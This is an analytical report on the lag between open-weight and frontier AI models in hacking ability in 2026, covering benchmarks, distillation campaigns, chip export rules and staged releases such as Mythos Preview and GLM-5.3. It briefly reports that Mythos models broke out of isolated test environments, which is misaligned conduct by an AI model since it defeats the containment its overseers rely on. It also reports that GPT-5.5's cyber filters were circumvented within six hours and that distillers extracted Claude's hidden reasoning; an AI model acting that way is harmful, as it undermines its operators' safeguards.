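| AISI | December 2026 | Three defended networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 |

### Why the estimates differ

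Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. CAISI's percentage scores for GLM-5.2 and three closed models show that the gap can be large on one test and small on another.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
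| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting tools in another programming language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Turning browser flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models score close to the maximum on the mathematics test, so it can't separate them. Epoch AI pointed out in June that the hacking benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were also nearly saturated, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at writing exploits. A composite index can also make a gap look small. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one such index, which covers nine tests of economically useful work, compared with 56 for Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5.

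None of these studies measures the lag for dangerous biology, and AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other fields. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it recorded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2's high score on the science test in the table, which includes some biology, suggests that textbook knowledge has spread widely. But the score is little evidence of whether the model could help someone whose experiment keeps failing.

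Developers can also train towards public benchmarks, either deliberately or by failing to filter the questions out of the training data. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. The two tests also differ in difficulty, so training towards benchmarks may not explain the whole difference. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its private software test.

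*How far behind are open models?* reports a gap between public and private results that fits this explanation, and suggests that the lag on real work may be even longer. But private tests can exaggerate the lag. To keep the questions secret, testers often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and those companies sometimes run them badly. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this may have raised its models' scores.

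Long tasks seem to favour closed models. GLM-5.2 lagged by about four months on AISI's short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated network. An agent that makes slightly more mistakes may do nearly as well on a short task but fail a long one. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete 32 steps in a row about 52% of the time, while one at 95% would do so only 19% of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the effect is probably smaller for them. AISI gives its network results less weight because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and it couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

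Most estimates leave out the models that developers never release. Epoch AI can score a model only if enough public benchmark results exist for it, so it measures the lag behind the best public models. The lag behind the leading laboratories' internal models must be longer. The December comparison has the same problem because it counts from the release of Mythos 5. Anthropic had shown Mythos Preview to selected partners two months earlier, in April. If that model could already attack the three networks equally well, the capability took about seven months to reach a downloadable model, not five.

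The estimated lag also depends on whether it is measured to a model's hosted release or to the release of its weights. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro were both available as hosted models before their weights came out, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation. Measuring to the hosted release therefore understates the lag for downloadable models by a week or two.

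Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This figure appears in the debate, but it doesn't measure how far downloadable models lag, because it doesn't account for American open-weight models such as Llama 3.1, which was at the frontier for a while, and it includes Chinese models that nobody can download.

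All of these estimates measure how long ago frontier models reached the level that open models have reached now. A developer deciding whether to withhold a new model needs to know how soon open models will match it, which can be a different length of time if progress is uneven. In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate of 4 to 7 months didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that, at least for attacks on small networks, that estimate was a decent forecast.

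### What a steady lag means

If the lag stays at five months, open-weight models improve as fast as the frontier did five months earlier. The lag hardly changed between June and November 2026, but what anyone could do with a downloaded model changed a lot. In June the best open model got about a third of the way through AISI's simulated attack. In July K3 got about halfway and finished it once, and by November K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on better-defended networks.

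The rise matters because harm depends on what a model can do, not on how far behind it is. In October 2026, Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. A closed model could probably have done this half a year earlier, but that lag didn't make the attacks any less effective.

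A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in hacking. But Mythos Preview, which appeared two months after Opus 4.6, scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, against GLM-5.2's 21.4%. The frontier had moved a long way in those two months. When progress is this fast, a few months of early access can be more useful to defenders, though they also have less time before the same ability is public.

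### What it takes to run one

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) puts K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion class. Developers often compress parameters to about four bits each, or 0.54 bytes with overheads. Even at that size, K3's parameters alone would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Holding them would take about 11 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, or 48 top gaming cards.

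Most users would have to rent such a machine. CAISI ran its copy of GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with H200 and newer chips. Many hosting companies also run open-weight models for customers, who pay by the token and need no hardware. Users who rely on a cloud company leave some trace, such as a payment record, and the company could cut them off if it noticed what they were doing.

Someone running a model on a home computer leaves no such trace, so the lag for small models matters separately. In August 2025, Epoch AI examined models that fit on one consumer graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. These models matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on a composite index and a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better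 one.

The graphics card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes. Epoch AI set aside about 7 for the text the model is working on, assuming a short text of about 8,000 tokens, and 2 for other software. That leaves room for about 40 billion parameters, roughly a seventieth of Kimi K3's total. Reasoning models often write 20,000 tokens or more, which would take about 16 gigabytes and leave room for only about 25 billion parameters. This limit would hinder a hacking agent more than someone asking questions about biology.

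There is little newer evidence, but Epoch AI's May 2026 data include one model small enough to be relevant. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3, which led the field 315 days earlier, scored 147.3, and their uncertainty ranges overlap widely. If that counts as a tie, the lag for a model of this size was still about ten months, within the range from 2025. The real lag may be somewhat longer, since small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks.

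## Why do capabilities spread, and what slows them?

Capabilities spread because training a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper, and because rivals can learn from the leading models and the people who build them. A shortage of advanced chips probably slows the spread most. On rough figures, falling costs alone would leave followers almost a year behind the frontier, so something else must explain why the lag in 2026 was closer to five months.

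### Falling costs

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes the spread of capabilities to the falling cost of the computation needed for training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of the saving came from AI chips, as the computation a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Better algorithms contributed more, halving the required computation every nine months.

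In the paper's notation, a developer who invests i dollars gets a compute budget b = f_h(i), which produces a model with performance p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first and can stay ahead while older ones spread.

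Suppose the cost of a fixed capability falls threefold a year, a little slower than the two rates above imply together, and a leading developer spends $900 million to train the first model with that capability.

| Years since the first model | Cost of the same capability | What $900 million buys, at the original prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $900 million | $900 million |
| 1 | $300 million | $2.7 billion |
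| 2 | $100 million | $8.1 billion |
| 3 | $33 million | $24.3 billion |

A company with $100 million to spend gets the capability after two years, and a university group with $1 million gets it after a little over six. By the time the company catches up, the leader can afford a model that would originally have cost nine times as much as its first one. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would always be about 25 months behind.

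In practice, budgets grow, which shortens the wait. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a follower's budget were a tenth as large but grew just as fast, the follower could buy 12 times as much each year (three times four) and would reach the leader's current level in about 11 months.

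A tenfold gap is realistic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. But in this simple model, a five-month lag corresponds to only a 2.8-fold gap. Followers therefore seem to get about 3.5 times as much from their money as the model predicts. Some of this apparent advantage may not be real, because the tenfold figure includes compute for experiments and serving customers, and the gap in training compute may be smaller.

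The leader's advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further spending gains almost nothing. Some attacks probably have a ceiling too, because once a model can reliably break into a badly defended network, a better model adds little against that target.

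The argument that big spenders reach dangerous capabilities first is weaker in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, needed about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A small group could build the first dangerous tool of this kind, leaving no large developer to stage its release.

### Training on a rival's answers

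Developers who are behind can catch up more cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to large numbers of prompts. Companies routinely distill their own models to make small, cheap versions. The leading American developers forbid rivals from distilling their models.

A model's reasoning is especially useful for training another model to imitate it, so providers usually show users only a summary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. Such grades can be used in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error.

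OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all complained about distillation in February 2026. In a memo to a US House committee, OpenAI said DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI also said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically (The News). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, which Google said it spotted in real time. Google attributed such attempts to companies and researchers around the world, not just Chinese ones.

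Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February it attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic also accused Alibaba. Anthropic accused Alibaba again in September, when ThePrint reported a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

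| Accuser and date | Accused | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2026 | Not named | Over 100,000 | Not stated |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba, May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

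The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their counts shouldn't be added together. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) puts the total for five campaigns at nearly 200 million exchanges. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's September list of seven Chinese laboratories also included Z.ai.

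These figures come from Anthropic, which loses business to the laboratories it accuses. It says it traced the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. But the networks of fraudulent accounts also carried ordinary customers' requests, and separating those from the campaigns' requests takes some judgement.

A rival may not need its own accounts to distill a model. Uren describes a grey market that sells Chinese customers access to Claude for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Some resellers offset their costs by selling logs of their customers' conversations to companies that train models. Much of the material for distillation may therefore come from people who were only using Claude to help with their work.

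### How much distillation shortens the lag

Anthropic argues that its Chinese rivals' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on distillation. Epoch AI found the evidence patchy and guessed that distillation reduces the compute a company needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

In the simple model above, where a follower's money buys 12 times as much each year, halving the compute the follower needs would shorten the lag by a little over three months. Cutting it by a factor of 3.5 would shorten the lag by six months, the whole difference between the predicted 11 months and the actual five. Distillation could explain roughly that much at most, because copied methods must account for some of the difference.

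Exchanges with a model can provide enough data for distillation. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to transfer much of R1's reasoning to smaller models. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange. On the same assumption, the exchanges attributed to Alibaba would total 1.5 trillion tokens.

Distillation is limited more tightly by how much the smaller model can absorb. R1 scored 97.3% on a mathematics test and 71.5% on graduate-level science questions. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% and 62.1%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% and 33.8%. Guessing would get 25% on the science test. Small distilled models seem to keep reasoning skills better than factual knowledge, so distillation may spread hacking ability more readily than biological expertise. The campaigns that Anthropic described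 in February also targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, and Anthropic's filters block the most dangerous biological answers, so rivals have less to collect.

It is also hard to produce a good agent by distillation alone. Epoch AI notes that reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so the follower must still build practice tasks and pay for the training. Distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in real use. Even the White House memo that accused Chinese companies in April said only that such products could appear comparable "on select benchmarks", according to ASIS International.

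The boldest claim is that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, attributes this claim to Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does mention one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model. But K3 came out only about five weeks after Fable 5, and US export controls kept customers from using Fable 5 for part of that time. So Fable's answers could have improved the last stage of K3's training but can't explain most of what K3 can do.

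### Further training and copied methods

A developer that is behind can often catch up without building a new model, because much recent progress comes from training an existing model further or giving it more time to reason. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, argues in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* that rivals adapt so quickly because they don't have to "pre-train a new model from scratch".

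Z.ai says GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking in October, has the same base as GLM-5.2. If so, its gains came from later training. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model also built on an existing one. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

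Followers also copy methods. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance, then others work out how it was done and close the gap. The paper divides recent history into early scaling, reasoning and agents, and finds that open-weight models took about half as long to catch up in each period as in the one before. These models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the agent period. Three points are weak evidence of a trend, particularly since the authors chose the periods and benchmarks themselves.

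Knowing that a capability is possible may make it much easier to reproduce. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months using only limited public information, though its version scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Epoch AI points out that copying still takes time, because even a company that knew the method on release day might need three months for a new training run.

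Frontier developers now publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but gave almost no such detail for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that efficiency improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies. These moves don't clearly favour followers, since people move in both directions and the richest laboratories pay best. Epoch AI puts typical pay for junior researchers at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

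Competition for users determines how soon a company releases what it has learned. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the agent period, compared with every 213 days in the early scaling period. Competition can also lead companies to publish their weights. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1. But companies change their minds. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Meta has retreated from open release and then partly returned to it. The lag for downloadable models therefore depends on a few business decisions as well as technical progress.

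### Scarce chips

US export rules stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, but until recently the companies could rent them abroad. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites reporting by The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive for Kimi K3. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned chips and using such chips in Thailand.

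A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this kind of remote use. Anyone supplying American chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs an export licence if the centre provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 750 H100 or 330 B200 chips. Running at 40% of their peak speed for three months, 750 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train R1. That is far too little to train a new 3-trillion-parameter model, but enough for a fair amount of further training on an existing one.

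In the week the US announced the rule, Moonshot responded by dropping a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, The Information reported in *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot had been looking for more of these chips since at least July for Kimi K4, which it planned to make much larger than K3, according to Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that it expects to go 12 months or more between major releases, up from six, if it loses all overseas computing.

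Less frequent releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last, because the lag grows every day until a better open model arrives. With a release every six months, the average lag is three months longer than the lag on release day, and with a release every 12 months, it is six months longer. Moonshot's delay would therefore add about three months to the average if no other company published a leading open model in the meantime.

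Other companies probably will. The rule doesn't limit American developers, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo was only about six months behind the frontier in December. Chinese companies can also keep improving the models they have, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.4. The estimates of delay come from unnamed insiders, and no major release has tested them yet. Chip limits may slow specialised biological models even less, because these can need very little compute.

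### Does withholding a model slow rivals down?

If distillation helps rivals catch up, withholding a model should lengthen the lag, because they can't train on answers they never see. Staged release would then create some of the time it needs to work. Rivals want the newest models. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter.

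But rivals who lose access to one model can distill another. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot has started distilling models from Google and Meta since OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. These models may be almost as useful. ClawBeat reports that the Alibaba campaign targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, neither of which was Anthropic's strongest model by then. Withholding one model probably does little to slow distillation while its developer and competitors sell others that are nearly as good. Uren thinks the brief export controls on Fable and Mythos probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they kept practically everyone from using the models.

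Release dates can help test whether rivals depend on a model's answers to match it. Suppose a developer withholds a model for two months, and rivals usually need five months to match a model on general sale. Rivals that depend on its answers should match it seven months after its first restricted use, while rivals that don't should take five months from that date, however long the developer withholds it. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were due about seven months after Mythos Preview went to partners and five months after Fable 5 went on general sale, which fits the first prediction. But earlier estimates of the lag in cyber capabilities already ranged from four to seven months, so this timing hardly rules out the second.

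Developers may already have more of the cases needed to test whether keeping a model private slows rivals. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If developers published the date each model finished training, researchers could check whether rivals took longer to match the models that stayed private longest. Researchers would have to compare models from the same period and account for the size of each advance, since developers tend to withhold the models that are hardest to match.

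If rivals depend on a model's answers, they should fall further behind on subjects where filters block those answers than on ordinary programming. The evidence so far is mixed. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability, which counts against this explanation, but Kimi K3 was far behind at writing browser exploits.

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment. A laboratory could train two copies of the same base model with equal compute, only one of them on a stronger model's answers, and test both on private tasks. Repeating this with answers from an older model would show how much a rival loses when it can't use the newest one.

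## What happened when developers held back their strongest models in 2026?

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026, but within 16 days OpenAI was selling a model that did about as well on several hacking tests. For about three months, Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at turning software flaws into working attacks. A downloadable model came close to it in late August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

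### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, along with Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model so they can find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so restricted access probably began in March.

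Anthropic gave two main reasons for holding back Mythos Preview. The model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic didn't yet have safeguards that would detect and block its most dangerous answers. The company planned to try new safeguards on a weaker Opus model first. It never intended to sell Mythos Preview to everyone, but it did want to sell models of that strength eventually.

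Anthropic described some of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found almost entirely by itself. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary user account. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that lets people check later that the company hasn't changed its description of the flaw.

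*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that the defenders in Glasswing went on to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The number fixed may be much smaller.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to pay for this work. After that, it charged $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, two and a half times what OpenAI later charged for GPT-6 Astra. A search that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $37.50, so the credits could pay for about 2.7 million searches.

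Safety may not have been the only motive. The news site The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might have been short of computing power, which would also explain why it started with about 50 organisations. But when Anthropic put a model of this class on general sale in June, it added filters that blocked some harmless requests from paying customers. A company worried only about capacity would have had little reason to add them, so they are some evidence that safety mattered.

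### GPT-5.5 and the first comparisons

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale on 23 April. AISI tested it and Mythos Preview and found them about equally good at hacking. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, according to *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests*, from gentic.news. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6%.

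Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten. This difference is too small to show that either model is better at this task. If both models had a 25% chance of success on each attempt, their totals would still differ about four times in five.

Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out that anyone could buy the OpenAI model. It also linked to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that was just as good with more help from the user. In June, the security company Aisle said its system was beating Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Axios added that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such a model.

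These results suggest that withholding Mythos Preview did little to keep attackers from getting AI that can find flaws. But an attacker also has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of something. ExploitBench tests this skill on known Chrome flaws. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash, through reading and changing memory that should be off limits, to running any code the attacker chooses. GPT-5.5 did much worse on it than Mythos Preview.

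| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hacking puzzles | 68.6% | 71.4% | gentic.news |
| CTF Archive Diamond, another set of hacking puzzles | 65.6% | 70.5% | CAISI |
| Simulated network, full completions | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | gentic.news |
| ExploitBench score | 57.2% | 40.7% | CAISI |
| ExploitBench score, with occasional human hints | 9.90 of 16 | 5.51 of 16 | The Decoder |
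| ExploitBench flaws fully exploited, with hints | 21 of 41 | 2 of 41 | The Decoder |

The hints made little difference to Mythos Preview. It scored 9.55 without them, while GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, dropped to 4.30. None of the other models in that test fully exploited any flaw.

The Decoder concluded from AISI's results that Anthropic could perhaps have skipped the restricted stage. Later results from ExploitBench weaken that argument, because they show that buyers of GPT-5.5 did not get most of the skill that set Mythos Preview apart. Epoch AI adds that some people who played down Mythos Preview were talking about an earlier, weaker version than the one Anthropic announced in April.

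CAISI ran its comparison with system-level safeguards off, so its scores show what the models can do, which may be more than customers can get from them. GPT-5.5's customers faced OpenAI's filters, but these weren't a very strong obstacle, because a way around them took only six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated the filters several times, but AISI couldn't confirm that the final version worked.

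### From a restricted model to restricted settings

On 9 June Anthropic began selling one model in two forms, Fable 5 for anyone and the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted users. It has kept this division since, apart from an interruption later that month, when the US government restricted both models and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5.

| Date in 2026 | For vetted users | On general sale |
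|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | No model of this class |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1 |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2 |

In April, outsiders couldn't send requests to Mythos Preview at all. Anthropic kept the whole model back for 63 days, until the June release let anyone with a credit card send requests to essentially the same model as Mythos 5. After that, only the filters kept them from its full hacking ability.

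Anthropic has also given more defenders access. On 6 October it opened a larger version of its Cyber Verification Program, with three tiers that all include Mythos 5.1 and later models. Glasswing members are moving to the Specialized Access tier. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the model is better at discovering vulnerabilities and less likely to break out of Anthropic's isolated test environments.

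OpenAI adopted a similar division. By 23 June it had made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for vetted security users, more capable and more permissive, and Axios reported that the new version beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. On 9 July it put GPT-5.6 Sol on general sale. *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, by the security company Penligent, reproduces OpenAI's own comparison, in which Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview 74.2% and Mythos 5 78%. By these figures, a general product almost matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits after 93 days.

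By then, completing the simulated network was no longer rare either. UK AISI and CAISI reported in July that four publicly released closed models had done it. The best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners would use it first, in controlled environments.

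Other people could use GLM-5.3 without waiting for the weights, through Z.ai subscriptions that started at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But Z.ai at first limited the model's most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users, KrASIA reported. This resembled the division between Fable and Mythos, except that Z.ai planned to end it after two weeks.

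Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks to make it better at finding flaws, but the model improved most at exploiting them. Z.ai wrote in its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training. A developer surprised in this way may not realize that a model is worth withholding until it is almost ready for release, which leaves little time to recruit partners or warn software makers.

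The company's test results show how uneven the model was.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai labels the third of these models "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes its CyberGym and ExploitBench scores to Mythos 5. eWeek's attribution is more plausible because Fable 5 would probably have passed this kind of work to Opus 4.8, which scored only 40% on ExploitBench, and because OpenAI's comparison also lists Mythos 5 at 78%.

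GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym by less than one percentage point, which could easily be luck because Z.ai ran the 1,507-task test only once. Its deficit on ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing, is much too large to be luck. In six hours, it solved 15% of the 869 tasks, while Mythos 5 solved 28% and Sol 34%. Extra time also helped the stronger models more. Going from two hours to six gave GLM-5.3 another 25 solutions and Mythos 5 another 66, so a patient attacker would have even more reason to prefer the stronger model.

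On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch page for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai released the model's weights on 28 August, as planned, and acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would modify or use them. The model's page on the download site Hugging Face later showed 37 compressed versions and 410,074 downloads in a month, though some of those downloads were surely repeats or automated.

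GLM-5.3 is also easier to run than Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its 753 billion parameters, compressed to about four bits each, would fill roughly 400 gigabytes of memory. Three Nvidia H200 chips could just hold that, compared with 11 for K3, though the text the model is processing also takes up memory.

### What outside testers found

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In an analysis Anthropic published twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues put the model's ability to build exploits in the same class as Mythos Preview's. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*, an article in Spanish, that GLM-5.3 produced a working browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), against 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance.

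Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours restricted release, so it had some interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous. It also had a commercial reason not to exaggerate a cheaper rival's ability. Other testers' findings mostly agree with Anthropic's, though none compare the model directly with Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research firm Irregular gave the model 13 multi-stage attacks to carry out, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but behind the leading closed ones, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported.

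By 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco takes this point from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. It weakens the case only a little, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, especially if the attacker ran it privately, and a month is a short time for an attack to be planned, carried out and traced.

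### How long each lead lasted

The lags below start on the day Anthropic announced the withheld model. Counting from the partners' first use would make the lags for Mythos Preview several weeks longer.

| Withheld model | Model that caught up | How people could get it | Lag in days | Where it caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
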